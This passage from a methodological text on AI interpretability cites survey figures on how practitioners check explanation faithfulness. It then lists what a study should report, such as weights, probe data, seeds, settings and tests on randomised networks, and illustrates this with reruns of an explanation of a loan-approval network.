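In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of the 34 respondents either didn't check whether an explanation was faithful or assumed it was because it matched their expectations. Not knowing how to check quality was one of the two most common difficulties, at 44.1%, and 26.5% had trouble choosing parameters. More respondents chose a method for its ease of use or documentation (52.9%) than for rigorous research behind it (29.4%).

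*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their claim, its assumptions, its uncertainty and the alternatives they could not rule out. Together with the sources of variation in earlier sections, this suggests that a study should report:

- the exact claim, including whether it concerns one network or everything a training recipe could produce, and for which inputs;
- the network's weights, since the architecture and training data don't determine them;
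- the probe data, including background records and any artificial inputs, with the code that generated them;
- every setting, including defaults and any settings that the researchers tried and rejected;
- the seeds, software versions, hardware and numerical precision;
- the results of all runs, with separate figures for new seeds, new probe data and retraining;
- a test of faithfulness on inputs that played no part in producing the explanation, and the same test on a suitable randomised network;
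- other explanations that fit about equally well.

A report on the loan network might state that yearly income came first in 31 of 50 reruns and monthly income in the other 19. It might add that both trees matched the network on every real applicant, but only the yearly tree matched it on 1,000 invented applicants whose yearly and monthly incomes disagreed. Another analyst could repeat all three checks if she had the weights, the code and both sets of applicants. She could also test the conclusion as well as the calculation by using new seeds and inventing her own applicants.
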